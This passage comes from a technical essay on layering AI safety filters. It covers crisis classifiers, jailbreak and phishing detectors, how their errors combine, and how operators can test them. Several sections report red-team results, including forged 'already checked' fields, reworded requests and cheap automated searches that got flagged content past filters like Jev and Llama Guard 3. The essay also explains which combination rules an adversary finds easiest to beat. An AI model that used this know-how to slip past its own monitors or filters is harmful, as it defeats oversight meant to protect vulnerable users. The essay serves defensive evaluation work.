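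An operator who tests MindGuard with single sentences may therefore underestimate it. The weakness matters most on a service where people open with the crisis, because the filter then has little context for the most urgent messages.

Farinhas and colleagues also report results on "adversarial" conversations, in which a language model played a patient in 145 scenarios, each run five times. The simulated patient began with harmless complaints, such as stress at work, and brought up a crisis at a preset turn. One of the chatbots tested carried on without a safety response in 25.1% of conversations, and adding MindGuard 4B reduced that share to 7.6%. This is good evidence that the filter helps when a crisis emerges late. But it doesn't show how well the filter handles evasion, because the simulated patient followed a strategy fixed in advance and didn't search for wording that the filter would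 miss. Farinhas and colleagues call the test an illustration, not an exhaustive measure of safety.

Anthropic's explicit list of what is out of scope for Fable 5's cyber classifiers includes fraud and scams that involve no malware or other cyber context, cheating in games, web scraping, and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. A single type of crime can be only partly in scope. Anthropic prohibits help with phishing that delivers malware, but an email that tricks an accountant into paying a false invoice would count as fraud and fall outside these classifiers.

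Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of the listed activities and that it doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't say which are which. A company that builds a product on Fable 5 and worries about invoice fraud can't tell from the list whether anything checks for it. Anthropic also says the classifiers may change, so the company would have to recheck the list after each update.

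### How a limit becomes a coverage gap

A coverage gap can appear without anyone making a false statement. The developer publishes what the filter doesn't cover, and the deployer wrongly assumes that another layer covers it.

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot for people reading a mystery novel and doesn't want it to give away the ending. The publisher installs two filters, each with a card that describes it accurately. The first card reads, "Checks replies for plot revelations. Judges each reply by itself." The second reads, "Detects users who ask for spoilers. Does not read replies."

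A product manager copies the two filter descriptions into a planning document as "spoiler filter, replies" and "spoiler filter, users", leaving out the words about judging each reply by itself. The person who approves the launch sees a filter on each side of the conversation and concludes that the system is covered.

Then a reader writes, "I'm starting to think it was the gardener." She isn't asking for a spoiler, so the second filter passes the message. The chatbot replies, "You have good instincts!" The reply reveals nothing by itself, so the first filter passes it, but together the two messages give away the ending. Both filters worked as designed, so making either one more accurate at its own task wouldn't prevent this. The publisher can either add a component that reads the two messages together, such as an exchange classifier, or accept an occasional spoiler.

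The same thing can happen with real filters. A Turkish service might use ModernBERT-TR Guardrail for users' messages and Mila's guardrail for the chatbot's replies. If Mila's guardrail doesn't work in Turkish, nothing checks the replies. Gaps can also open when the product changes and the filters stay the same. ROOST points out that most open safety models can't process audio, so if a company adds voice to a text chatbot, its filters may no longer receive anything to check.

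ROOST sensibly encourages developers to stack general filters with specialised ones such as Mila's, since no single filter in the table above covers every kind of exchange. To find the gaps, the operator can list the kinds of exchange that matter and, next to each, the component that should catch it and the evidence that it does. The absence of a disclaimer shouldn't count as evidence. In the publisher's case, the row for "reader guesses correctly and chatbot confirms it" would have been empty.

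### Jev, a filter with unmeasured weaknesses

An operator can also read every published limit and still not know how serious any of them is. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, is an example. A developer gives it content and preset questions, such as whether a message is a jailbreak attempt, and it returns a probability for each possible answer rather than writing text. TypeSafe released it in early access on September 15, 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). ByteChef, a tool for building automated workflows, offers it as a ready-made guardrail for users' messages and for replies. ByteChef's guardrails fail closed, meaning that they block content if a check can't run, but this doesn't protect against a check that runs normally and gives the wrong answer.

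TypeSafe's documentation for Jev lists nine weaknesses, including that adversarial content can change Jev's answers and that irrelevant content makes it less accurate. TypeSafe doesn't quantify any of them, so an operator can't tell whether an attack works once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand. TypeSafe also publishes the questions it recommends for screening messages, along with thresholds for acting on the answers, so an attacker doesn't have to guess them.

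Within weeks, outside researchers compared Jev with five general-purpose language models acting as judges and with two kinds of purpose-built filter from Meta, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2 (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Same Attack, Different Judge*). The four tasks were moderating users' requests, detecting instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, choosing an agent's next action, and recognising phishing emails. Every system received the same content, with the same 100 cases in most conditions, and the experiment took more than 64,000 calls.

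The attacker in this study controls the content but can't edit the questions or the thresholds. By default, the attacker has also read TypeSafe's recommended questions. An attack succeeds if the system passes a case that it flagged without the attack. Li and colleagues also resubmitted unchanged content to each system to measure how often its decisions changed. Jev changed its decision on 1% of repeated moderation requests, while the language models changed theirs on about 5% to 9%, so a small effect on a language model could easily be noise.

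| | Jev | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged, no attack | 79% | 79–89% |
| Harmless requests flagged, no attack | 27% | 9–17% |
| Flagged requests passed after forged input fields | 0% | Up to 9% |
| Phishing emails flagged, no attack | 62% | 61–81% |
| Flagged phishing emails passed after the strongest forgery | 29% | 8–33% |

The forged fields are data that an attacker adds to make the content look already checked or approved. In moderation, Li and colleagues tried eight such forgeries, and none got a blocked request past Jev. In phishing detection, the most effective forgeries got 19% to 29% of the flagged emails through, while the least effective got only 3% through. These rates come from only 62 flagged emails, so the 29% rate is 18 emails, with a confidence interval of 18% to 40%.

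Li and colleagues suggest that Jev does well when there is a clear rule to check, and less well when it has to weigh a sender, links, urgency and tone together. That fits their results, but phishing was the only task that required weighing such cues together, and they tested it on one collection of English emails.

The harmless requests in this test deliberately resemble harmful ones, so Jev's false alarm rate on ordinary traffic is probably much lower than the 27% measured here. The comparison with the language models is more informative, because Jev and the models were tested on the same requests. Li and colleagues think Jev's strictness explains both its resistance to the forgeries and its false alarms.

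The largest effect in the study was on Llama Guard 3. When the attacker added one sentence about an email's purpose, Llama Guard 3 missed 62% of the phishing it had previously flagged, while Jev missed none. But even before that change, Llama Guard 3 had flagged only 52% of the phishing emails. Meta trained it to recognise harmful content, without special training in phishing, so this partly reflects which harms it covers. An operator who reused it as a phishing filter because its description mentioned safety would have a weak filter that is also easy to fool.

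### What counts as a bypass

The most successful attack on moderation replaced a harmful request with one that still mentioned the harmful act but was only for a general explanation of why someone might do it. After this change, GPT-6 Astra passed 56% of the requests it had previously blocked, compared with 9% for Jev. Li and colleagues caution that a pass here "is not necessarily a mistake", because explaining why people do something does little harm. Jev may have been judging the harmful act mentioned in the message, while the language models judged the answer requested.

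Li and colleagues didn't record what the chatbot would have written next, so we can't tell whether these passes were failures. If it would have explained only the motives, GPT-6 Astra was right to pass the message and Jev's block was a false alarm. If it would have added instructions, the pass was a serious miss. The 56% could therefore mean either that GPT-6 Astra is easy to evade or that it interprets requests more accurately.

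Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *DecisionRobust*. They tested 30 model set-ups on text tasks, and measured attack success fell substantially once they checked whether the attack had changed the correct answer. For a safety filter, an edit that turns a harmful request into a harmless one should change the decision.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, dealt with this by keeping only altered inputs that left the right answer unchanged, 5,586 in total. Their attacks still reversed 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions, while resending the same input reversed only 0.17%. The 46.3% rate isn't directly comparable with Li and colleagues' moderation results, which look far better, because the two studies used different questions and attacks.

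The two studies also give different impressions of how far an operator can trust Jev's confidence. In Li and colleagues' study, the attack that asked for motives got seven requests past Jev, but its confidence was low on all seven, so an operator could have sent them to a human reviewer. Hu and colleagues assumed a service that acts only on decisions above a confidence threshold of 0.8, and 23.5% of the decisions it acted on during their attacks were still wrong. Success against one attack is therefore not enough reason to rely on a confidence threshold against others.

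TypeSafe's warning that adversarial content can change Jev's answers was accurate in all of these cases. But an operator would need very different precautions against a forgery that never works than against one that gets 29% of flagged phishing through.

### Should developers publish limits?

The main argument for publishing a filter's limits is that operators can't fill a gap they don't know about. The Turkish service above can add a filter for replies only if someone tells it that the first filter doesn't check them. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that developers should measure and accurately describe how uneven AI models are, since a model can do expert work on one task and fail at another that most people find easy. For a filter, that would mean publishing error rates for each task instead of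 a general warning.

Publishing a filter's weaknesses also helps outsiders test it. Li and colleagues started from TypeSafe's list of weaknesses. The warning about adversarial content motivated all of their attacks, some of which worked. The warning about irrelevant content led them to pad harmful requests with harmless text, which got at most 5% of the requests past any system. They consider the padding result inconclusive because part of the experiment didn't work as intended, but it raises the possibility that some of the listed weaknesses matter much less than others.

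Secrecy may not protect a filter for long, either. Anyone can download Mila's guardrail and experiment with it in private. Jev can't be downloaded, but it is cheap to query. Li and colleagues ran an automated search on 50 requests that Jev had blocked. The search got five through in a little over three minutes and cost about five cents.

The argument against publication is that it saves attackers this work. Skilled attackers would probably find a weakness anyway, so publication may mainly help people who lack the skill or patience to look for one. With a crisis filter, someone who wants to hide their distress could also learn which kinds of message it tends to miss. Few people in crisis are likely to read a model card, but the information could reach them through social media, as substitutes for forbidden words already have.

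Anthropic's approach to cybersecurity has elements of both arguments. Anthropic cites the security community's view that responsible disclosure of software vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers. But a software company can often release a patch along with the disclosure, while a filter's weakness may have no quick fix. Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks allows for this. A technique that is already public scores higher than one a trusted researcher keeps confidential, and Anthropic may raise the rating further if it sees no fix coming. So it publishes what its classifiers cover and asks researchers to report working jailbreaks to it for review.

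SonderMind (2026), a mental health company, released test conversations with labels that licensed clinicians had reviewed. Many of the conversations are ambiguous cases close to the line between safe and unsafe. To protect its own systems, the company withheld the instructions that its guardrails run on. Other developers can use the data to test their filters, but they can't copy SonderMind's guardrails or study exactly how they work.

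None of this evidence isolates the effect of publication. In the closest comparison, Li and colleagues hid Jev's probabilities from the automated search and gave it only the final decision. The search then succeeded on 4 of 50 requests instead of 5. Against GPT-6 Astra, it succeeded on 14 instead of 11. These differences could be chance, although successful searches against Jev needed fewer queries when the probabilities were visible (a median of 4 instead of 6). But hiding a filter's scores is different from not publishing its limits, and the attacks in the study came from people who had read TypeSafe's documentation. Researchers attacked Jev quickly, but they might have attacked a popular new product whatever its maker had published.

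A direct test of whether publishing a filter's limits helps operators more than attackers would need two experiments. In the first, two groups of red-teamers would attack the same filter with the same budget and time, but only one group would see the list of limits. In the second, two groups of operators would each assemble a set of filters, one group with the list and one without. Most of the benefit of publication should appear in the second experiment, as fewer coverage gaps.

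Until someone runs such a test, developers have to use their judgement, and whether to disclose a limit probably depends on the limit. An attacker can discover with a few messages that a filter ignores replies or doesn't understand Turkish, so hiding these facts gains little and leaves operators to discover them through failures. Weaknesses to deliberate evasion are more sensitive. A developer can publish how often attacks succeeded, what the attackers knew and how many attempts they had, but withhold the attacks until it has a fix.

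## Combining filters built on different assumptions

A general chatbot needs one filter for people in distress and another for people seeking dangerous information, so its operator will probably run several at once. The operator must decide how many filters have to fire before the system acts, and what to do when two of them would trigger different responses. Adding a second filter can help a lot, do nothing or make the system worse, depending on the rule that combines the filters and whether they make the same mistakes.

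### Either filter, both filters or a cascade

Suppose filter A misses a share $m_A$ of the true cases and wrongly flags a share $f_A$ of the harmless messages, and filter B misses $m_B$ and wrongly flags $f_B$. Let $m_{AB}$ be the share of true cases that both miss, and $f_{AB}$ the share of harmless messages that both flag. If the system acts when either filter fires, its rates of misses ($M$) and false alarms ($F$) are

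$$M_{\text{either}} = m_{AB}, \qquad F_{\text{either}} = f_A + f_B - f_{AB}$$

If it acts only when both fire, they are

$$M_{\text{both}} = m_A + m_B - m_{AB}, \qquad F_{\text{both}} = f_{AB}$$

Acting when either filter flags reduces misses and adds false alarms, and acting only when both flag does the opposite. These formulas always hold, but developers rarely publish $m_{AB}$ or $f_{AB}$. Using $m_{AB} = m_A m_B$ and $f_{AB} = f_A f_B$ instead is correct only if the filters' errors are independent. For misses, independence means that B is no more likely to miss a crisis because A missed it.

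In a cascade, the second filter sees only what the first one flags. The system therefore acts only if both flag a message, and its error rates are the same as when it waits for both filters. If the first stage catches 95% of true cases and the second catches 95% of those that reach it, the cascade catches

$$0.95 \times 0.95 = 90.25\%$$

This calculation does not assume that the stages are independent, because the second figure describes only the cases that reach the second stage. A developer who instead tests the second stage on all true cases and then multiplies the two figures is assuming independence.

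The cascade in this example misses nearly 10% of true cases, about twice as many as its first stage would miss alone. To catch 95% overall, two equally good stages would each have to catch about 97.5%. Developers therefore usually give the first stage a low threshold and use the second to remove false alarms.

A cascade saves computation. If checking a message takes 1 unit of computation at the first stage and 20 at the second, and the first stage passes 5% of messages to the second, the average is 2 units per message instead of 21. Acting whenever either filter flags a message saves almost no computation, because the second filter has to check everything the first one cleared, which is nearly all traffic.

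### When filters share mistakes

The table uses invented numbers for a million messages, 1,000 of them from people in crisis. Each filter misses 10% of the crises and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages. When the filters share errors, filter B misses 80% of the crises that filter A misses and repeats half of A's false alarms.

| Rule | Errors | Missed crises | False alarms | Share of flags that are true |
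|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | – | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Act if either fires | Independent | 10 | 19,880 | 5% |
| Act if either fires | Shared | 80 | 14,985 | 6% |
| Act only if both fire | Independent | 190 | 100 | 89% |
| Act only if both fire | Shared | 120 | 4,995 | 15% |

Acting when either filter flags a message cuts the miss rate from 10% to 1% if the filters' errors are independent. If the filters mostly miss the same messages, the rate falls only to 8%, and the operator gets about 5,000 extra false alarms. Acting only when both filters flag a message makes almost 90% of flags correct if errors are independent. But two crisis filters are likely to flag many of the same harmless messages, such as sad song lyrics, and if half of the false alarms coincide, only 15% of flags are correct.

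Most combined filters probably make some of the same errors. Developers often train filters on similar data or start from the same base model, and some messages are hard for any filter to classify because they contain so little information.

An operator can also catch more crises by lowering the threshold of its existing filter, so a second filter should do better than that. Raising MindGuard 8B's sensitivity from 90% to 95% increases its false alarm rate by 2.3 percentage points. A second filter that adds as many false alarms is worth having only if it catches more than half of the crises MindGuard misses at 90% sensitivity.

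To find out whether two filters miss the same messages, the operator has to run both on the same data and count the unsafe messages that both miss, which takes many unsafe examples. On the 42 or so unsafe turns in MindGuard's test set, two filters that each miss 10% would share 0.4 misses on average if their errors were independent, and about 3.4 if 80% of each filter's misses were shared. With counts this small, chance could easily hide the difference.

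Filters can also disagree because their developers defined what counts as a crisis differently. MindGuard treats some passive suicidal thoughts as safe, while another filter may count any wish to be dead as a crisis. An operator who acts when either filter flags a message adopts the broader definition without having chosen it, and one who waits until both flag it adopts the narrower one.

### When an adversary looks for the gap

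Adding a second filter doesn't help with a harm that the second filter doesn't cover. If filter A misses 10% of requests for help with weapons and filter B only looks for people in crisis, B catches none of the requests that A misses. The two together still miss 10%, and an adversary seeking help with weapons only has to get past A.

Filters can differ in the behaviour they expect from users as well as in the topics they cover. For example, an operator might combine a crisis filter built for people who write sincerely with a weapons filter built to withstand adversaries.

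| | User writes plainly | User rewords the request to get past the filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-harm** | Crisis filter covers this | Neither filter was built for this |
| **Weapons** | Weapons filter covers this | Weapons filter covers this |

The crisis filter covers self-harm and the weapons filter resists evasion, but neither does both. The system can therefore miss a person in crisis who hides it, such as a teenager who presents a question about self-harm methods as fiction. The crisis filter may take the fictional framing at face value, and the weapons filter doesn't check for self-harm.

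Even when both filters cover the harm, the rule that combines them changes how hard an adversary has to work. If the system acts when either filter flags a message, the adversary needs one message that gets past both. If it acts only when both flag the message, as in a cascade, getting past one is enough. Suppose each new version of a request has a 10% chance of passing each filter, and the adversary tries 20 versions. With one filter, the chance that at least one version gets through is 88%. With two filters whose errors are independent, the chance is 18% if either can block and 98.5% if both must agree. If either can block but the second filter misses 80% of what the first missed, the chance is 81%, only slightly lower than with one filter.

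The phishing test by Li and colleagues shows the same thing with real filters, although they tested each one separately. The added sentence made Llama Guard 3 miss most of the emails it had caught before, but Jev still caught all of the ones it had. Under that attack, a system that flagged an email when either filter did would still have flagged at least the 62 out of 100 that Jev caught. A system that required both filters to flag it could have flagged at most about 20.

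A similar sentence had the opposite effect on Prompt Guard 2, which Meta trained to detect hidden instructions. It raised the share of them that the filter flagged from 66% to 100%. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such attacks treats a comment about the input as a sign of an attack. Different training can therefore produce different mistakes, which is what an operator wants from stacked filters. But the Prompt Guard 2 test used a different task and different material, so it doesn't show that the two Meta filters would catch each other's misses.

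### The case for stacking

Mila and ROOST both present the Suicide Prevention Guardrail as one layer among several. Mila argues that general-purpose filters aren't enough because suicide-related risk is harder to recognise than most harmful content, and some users test boundaries or use coded language. It also doesn't want the guardrail to replace human review, professional care or crisis support. ROOST calls the approach "safety-in-depth" and compares it to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. A narrow filter is easy to add because it is small, fast and cheap to run alongside the developer's existing safeguards.

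ROOST also advises organisations to combine filters with different strengths, for example by pairing a reasoning model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard with a faster, cheaper filter or a specialised one like Mila's. The right mix depends on an organisation's budget, how quickly it needs answers, how many violations it sees and how many of them are complex. OpenAI reports that its reasoning filter does especially well when a harm is changing quickly, when a subject is too nuanced for small classifiers, or when there are too few examples to train one. It is a poor choice for checking every message on a busy service because it takes longer to answer.

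The delivery company DoorDash already moderates messages this way, according to a talk published by InfoQ. A small classifier lets through messages it classifies as safe and sends the rest to a language model, which scores them on several scales. The system then chooses a response based on the scores. This reserves the more expensive model for messages the classifier doesn't pass, but it also means the language model can't catch an unsafe message that the classifier wrongly lets through.

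These are sensible arguments, and OpenAI also calls layered defence "essential to building safer AI systems". But neither Mila nor ROOST reports results for a combined system, and the published test scores are for Mila's guardrail alone. ROOST says the guardrail consistently has higher recall than general-purpose filters on suicide assistance. That is a good reason to install it, but it doesn't show whether an operator should also keep the general filter for that purpose. If the general filter misses everything that Mila's guardrail misses, keeping it would add only false alarms.

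ROOST seems aware that this information is missing. It invites members of its model community to share where their filters overlap, where gaps remain and what it costs to run models in sequence. The most useful thing they could publish would be each filter's error rates on the same messages.

Stacked filters also take work to maintain. Ponak, in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, points out that a company with separate filters for different formats has to write the same policy several times, reconcile the filters' answers, and check that the versions stay consistent. Mistral's filter, Shieldstral, avoids some of this work by handling text and images in one model. It answers one yes-or-no question per call, so an operator can give it a new policy by writing a new question. Using one model is simpler than stacking different ones, but it gives less protection against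 shared mistakes, because the model may miss the same kind of content on every question.

### Evidence from combined systems

No study discussed here combines a crisis filter with a filter against adversaries and tests the system with both sincere users and adversaries. The evidence on mismatched threat models is therefore indirect. It comes from systems whose parts were all designed for sincere users or all designed for adversaries.

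The two-stage cascade that Cunningham and colleagues attacked for 1,700 hours belongs to the second group, as do the pipelines in *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026). *STACK* found that layers that stopped existing attacks involving clearly catastrophic requests failed completely against 71% of attacks designed for layered systems.

Farinhas and colleagues attached several filters to a chatbot, one at a time, for the automated red-teaming described earlier. They counted the crises that the chatbot ignored and measured how often it engaged with dangerous content in a way that could encourage or help the patient, whether or not it had noticed the crisis. The figures below are for the chatbot GLM-4.6. Those for the general-purpose filter are calculated from the reported reductions of 44% and 50%.

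| System | Crisis ignored | Harmful engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| With the best general-purpose filter (gpt-oss-safeguard 120B) | About 14% | About 7% |
| With MindGuard 4B | 7.6% | 3.3% |

Two other chatbots showed the same pattern. The results support adding a crisis filter to a chatbot that already has some safety training, and they suggest that a specialised filter helps more than a much larger general one. They don't show what happens when an operator uses both. Adding the general filter to MindGuard could have brought the 7.6% close to zero or left it unchanged.

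The chatbot and the filter also form a kind of stack, since either can notice the crisis. With MindGuard attached, the system still ignored 30% as many crises as the chatbot alone (7.6 / 25.1). On messages written by psychologists, MindGuard missed only 5% to 10% at the thresholds Farinhas and colleagues report. One explanation for the gap is that the crises a chatbot overlooks are also harder for a filter. But the chatbot may sometimes have ignored the instruction it received after a flag, and the two tests used different messages, so the comparison is only suggestive.

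MindGuard may have had two advantages in this test. Farinhas and colleagues trained it on simulated conversations built from scenarios much like the attacks, and the language model that labelled its training data, GLM-4.6, also judged whether the chatbot had responded properly. The gap between MindGuard and the best general-purpose filters was smaller on the conversations with psychologists, where neither advantage applies in the same way.

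### A classifier, a second check and a protocol

Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Sword Health, tested a more complete system in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*. The system's first stage is a small classifier trained like MindGuard, with a low threshold so that it misses few crises. A flag at this stage only sends the message to a second check.

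The second check is a general-purpose model, GPT-5-chat, with instructions based on a clinical policy. It confirms a flag if there are signs of present risk, and dismisses flags raised by metaphors, accounts of past events, or academic discussion of violence or risky behaviour. If it confirms the flag, the system adds a protocol to the chatbot's instructions before the chatbot replies. Under this protocol, the chatbot should acknowledge what the person has said, ask for clarification if the risk is unclear, and point to suitable help. The protocol stays in force over the following turns so that the chatbot doesn't restart the procedure with every message.

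To test this, Areias and colleagues wrote 200 patient profiles based on real posts about mental health and had a language model play the patients. The chatbot was either GPT-5-chat or the open model Qwen3.5-27B. When the system first confirmed a crisis, the conversation split into two versions, one with the protocol and one without any safety layer. Five licensed psychologists rated the 662 conversations without knowing that they were comparing two conditions.

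In the 400 conversations with the safety layer, the system caught 92% of those that contained a crisis (about 243 of 264) and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones (about 20 of 136). But it often reacted late. In 55 of the 264 crisis conversations, it reacted two or more turns after the first psychologist saw a risk, and in another 37 it was one turn late.

| Chatbot | Proper response without the safety layer | Proper response with it | Improvement (95% credible interval) |
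|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 62.9% | 88.5% | 25.6 points (7 to 50) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.3% | 87.5% | 59.2 points (39 to 74) |

These are large improvements, especially since the weaker chatbot ended up level with the stronger one. There was no clear sign that the protocol made the chatbots overreact to the crises, and the psychologists rated the connection with the patient slightly better for Qwen and about the same for GPT-5-chat. But they often disagreed on these ratings, which is one reason the intervals are so wide.

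It is harder to say how much of the result is due to stacking the two filters. The error rates for whole conversations describe the classifier and the second check together, so they don't show how many real crises the second check dismissed. There was also no comparison with a chatbot that had the protocol from the start of every conversation. That would cost less to run than two filters and might achieve much of the same effect, though the chatbot would probably overreact more.

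Areias and colleagues assessed response quality only in conversations where a psychologist saw a risk, so they don't know how the protocol affected safe conversations that it entered by mistake. If 2% of conversations contained a crisis and the error rates stayed the same, only about 11% of flagged conversations would be true cases. The protocol's clarifying question should soften many of the false alarms, but nobody measured whether it does.

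No one tried to evade the system, either. It acts only when both stages agree, so an adversary needs to fool only one of them, and the second check would be the obvious target. That check dismisses academic discussion, which is right for a sincere student, but the users in Schoene and Canca's tests also claimed an academic purpose after saying they wanted to hurt themselves. The second check is supposed to weigh the whole conversation, which should help if the person disclosed their intent earlier. If they never did, the check that makes the system gentler with sincere users may also make it easier to evade.

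### When one message calls for two responses

Filters designed for different users can both classify a message correctly and still trigger incompatible responses. For example, a person might write that they can't go on and, in the same message, try to make the chatbot ignore its safety rules. The crisis filter is meant to keep the conversation open and offer a helpline, while the jailbreak filter is meant to block the message.

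The main check in ByteChef's *Guardrails* blocks a message as soon as any attached detector fires, and returns the same text whichever detector it was. The documentation's example text is "I cannot process this request due to content policy." One detector covers self-harm along with sexual, violent, hateful and illegal content, so unless the operator plans for this case, a person who writes about wanting to die could get that reply.

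The operator can do better, because the output lists which detectors fired and a later step can respond to the block. But the detector's name doesn't distinguish self-harm from pornography, so an operator would need to write a custom detector for self-harm with its own response.

TypeSafe's recommended recipe for Jev plans for the conflict. As Li and colleagues describe it, a developer asks Jev four yes-or-no questions about each message and has it rate, from 0 to 3, how much harm would follow if the chatbot complied. The recipe turns Jev's probability for each yes-or-no question into one of four actions: pass, review, block or support. The support action sends the message to a separate path.

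| Question | Probability of 0.35 to 0.70 | Probability of 0.70 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a jailbreak attempt? | Review | Block |
| Does it ask for help with physical harm or breaking the law? | Review | Block |
| Does it ask for a personal medical decision? | Review | Review |
| Might the sender be considering self-harm? | Review | Support |

A harm score of 2 or more turns a review into a block. If several actions apply, support comes first, then block, then review. The next table uses invented scores to show what the recipe does with four messages.

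| Self-harm | Jailbreak | Harm score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.5 | Support |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 2.5 | Block |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 2.5 | Block |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.0 | Review |

Putting support first is humane and works well for the first message, but the results for the second and third are more troubling. When the probability of self-harm falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the person is blocked instead of supported, even if there is no sign of a jailbreak. A probability of 0.60, if accurate, still means the sender is more likely than not to be considering self-harm. The recipe is most likely to give this response, its coldest, to people who only hint at a crisis while asking for something dangerous.

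A developer could fix this without retraining anything. The system could respond to a self-harm probability as low as 0.35 with gentle support, such as asking how the person is doing, and use the harm score only to decide what information to withhold.

### Which response should win

A message that triggers both filters could come from someone in distress, an adversary pretending to be in distress, or a novelist. An operator can compare rules for which filter takes priority by checking what response each of these senders would get under each rule.

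| Rule | Person in distress who is trying to evade the filter | Adversary who pretends to be in distress | Novelist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block first | A refusal and no help | A refusal | A refusal |
| Support first, and answer the request | Help, but also the dangerous content | The dangerous content | The answer and a helpline |
| Follow the filter with the higher score | Either of the above | The dangerous content, if the pretence is convincing | Either of the above |
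| Withhold the content and offer support | Help without the dangerous content | A helpline | An answer without some details, and a helpline |

Putting support first is risky if the support path answers the original request, because an adversary could then add signs of distress to turn a block into an answer. The recipe for Jev leaves the design of the support path to the developer, who has to make sure that it withholds everything a block would.

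Following the filter with the higher score makes little sense. A score of 0.8 may correspond to very different probabilities in two filters, because the developers trained them on different mixtures of messages. Even when the probabilities are accurate, a less likely explanation of a message can matter more.

The best rule here is usually to withhold the content and offer support, which earlier also seemed the best way to treat people in distress who evade safeguards. The operator doesn't need to know who sent the message, because showing a helpline to an adversary does almost no harm, and the novelist is still better off than with a refusal.

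This rule requires the system to keep the two findings separate until it has decided on both. Some filters, such as MindGuard, make that impossible. It gives each message a single label, so if a message suggests both suicide and violence towards someone else, the output omits the less urgent risk. Jev suits this purpose much better because it keeps a probability for each question. The system also has to run both filters before it acts, because if the jailbreak filter runs first and blocks the message, the crisis filter never checks it. The filters should send their findings to the code that makes the decision, not write them into the text that the next filter reads, because attackers forged such verdicts with some success in the phishing test of Jev.

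Even with this rule, some responses exclude each other. For example, only one model can write the reply. Anthropic sends many flagged requests to a less capable model, whereas OpenAI (2025) describes routing conversations with signs of acute distress to models it considers better suited to them. If a message triggers both kinds of flag, the operator has to choose. Keeping the more suitable model and having it refuse the dangerous part may be best for the person, but this depends on the model continuing to refuse. If the operator switches to the less capable model, it can insert a crisis protocol, which brought a much weaker chatbot up to the level of a stronger one in the study by Areias and colleagues.

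Danger to other people is another exception. When the psychologists in that study were evenly split between self-harm and harm to others, Areias and colleagues counted the message as harm to others, because clinicians have a duty to protect possible victims. They used this rule to label the test data, but an operator could use it to choose which messages a human reviewer sees first. It shouldn't determine whether the sender gets support, since someone who threatens a former partner may also be suicidal.

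Account limits need a separate rule because they can shut out a person in crisis who keeps asking about methods. The operator could choose not to count blocks that coincide with a crisis flag, but adversaries would then have a reason to fake distress in every message. It is better to keep counting those blocks and have a person review the account before any suspension, which takes staff time only for the few accounts that repeatedly trigger both filters.

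## Testing the whole system with both kinds of user

An operator who combines a crisis filter with a filter against adversaries has to test the two together. The test should start with sincere messages, move on to people in distress who evade the filter, and finish with adversaries who adapt. Sincere messages come first because the operator needs them to set the thresholds. If the operator makes a filter stricter after a successful attack, they have to repeat the earlier tests, since the change may block more harmless users.

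### Three rounds of tests

The first round needs harmless messages from real users. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several jailbreak detectors to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. On prompts from real chatbot users, one detector flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the chatbot model. Resetting the thresholds on real prompts reduced the false alarms but also revealed types of attack that the detectors mostly missed. Tests should therefore report results for each type of attack separately.

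Real traffic contains too few crisis messages to measure sensitivity, so the operator needs a separate test set of them. The operator can then combine the two error rates with the base rate, as in the earlier tables. A low miss rate alone doesn't show that a filter is useful. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for filters that handle several media, one small model scored 80.3 for safety but only 34.5 for utility because it flagged so much harmless content.

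People in distress react to what the chatbot says, so a fixed list of messages can't test how they evade a filter. The second round therefore needs simulated users. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes VERA-MH, a test for which clinicians wrote ten simulated users with four levels of suicide risk. Some disclose their risk openly and others hold back. An operator could add users who reword a request after a refusal, give a new reason for asking, or start a new conversation.

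Clinicians should judge whole conversations in this round, including how quickly the system reacted. They will not always agree on when the risk began. In the study by Areias and colleagues, among conversations where at least two annotators saw a risk, they placed its start at the same turn in only 61.3%. A system that reacts one turn after the labelled start may therefore not be late.

In the third round, testers use adaptive attacks. The operator should state how much time the testers have and what they know about the filters. Some testers should attack the self-harm protections, since both filters may miss deliberate evasion on that topic.

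### Which layer caught it

The operator should run each filter alone on the same cases before testing the whole system, because otherwise it can't tell which component produced a good result. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests at a time to a chatbot with a text filter in front of it, and counted how many the filter and the chatbot each refused.

| What the filter read | Blocked by the filter | Refused by the chatbot | Filter's share of refusals |
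|---|---|---|---|
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| Placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

All three tests would look the same in a report that gave only the total. The last one can't happen in real use, because a filter that could read the plain request would already have undone the disguise. Testers can still create it by accident if their software gives the filter the benchmark's original request instead of the attacker's version.

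The same problem affects published scores for chatbots. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got a perfect safety score, but only because the companies' moderation systems blocked every attack before the model ran. The score doesn't measure how either model would respond to a message that got through.

For each case, the operator should record every filter's score and decision, whether the chatbot refused, and exactly what the user received. SonderMind labels its test conversations with one of three responses: no issue, show resources and continue, or block with a fixed message. These labels are more useful than "caught" and "missed", because the system fails a suicidal teenager if it responds with a fixed refusal, even when the filter was right to flag the message.

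### The Ash study

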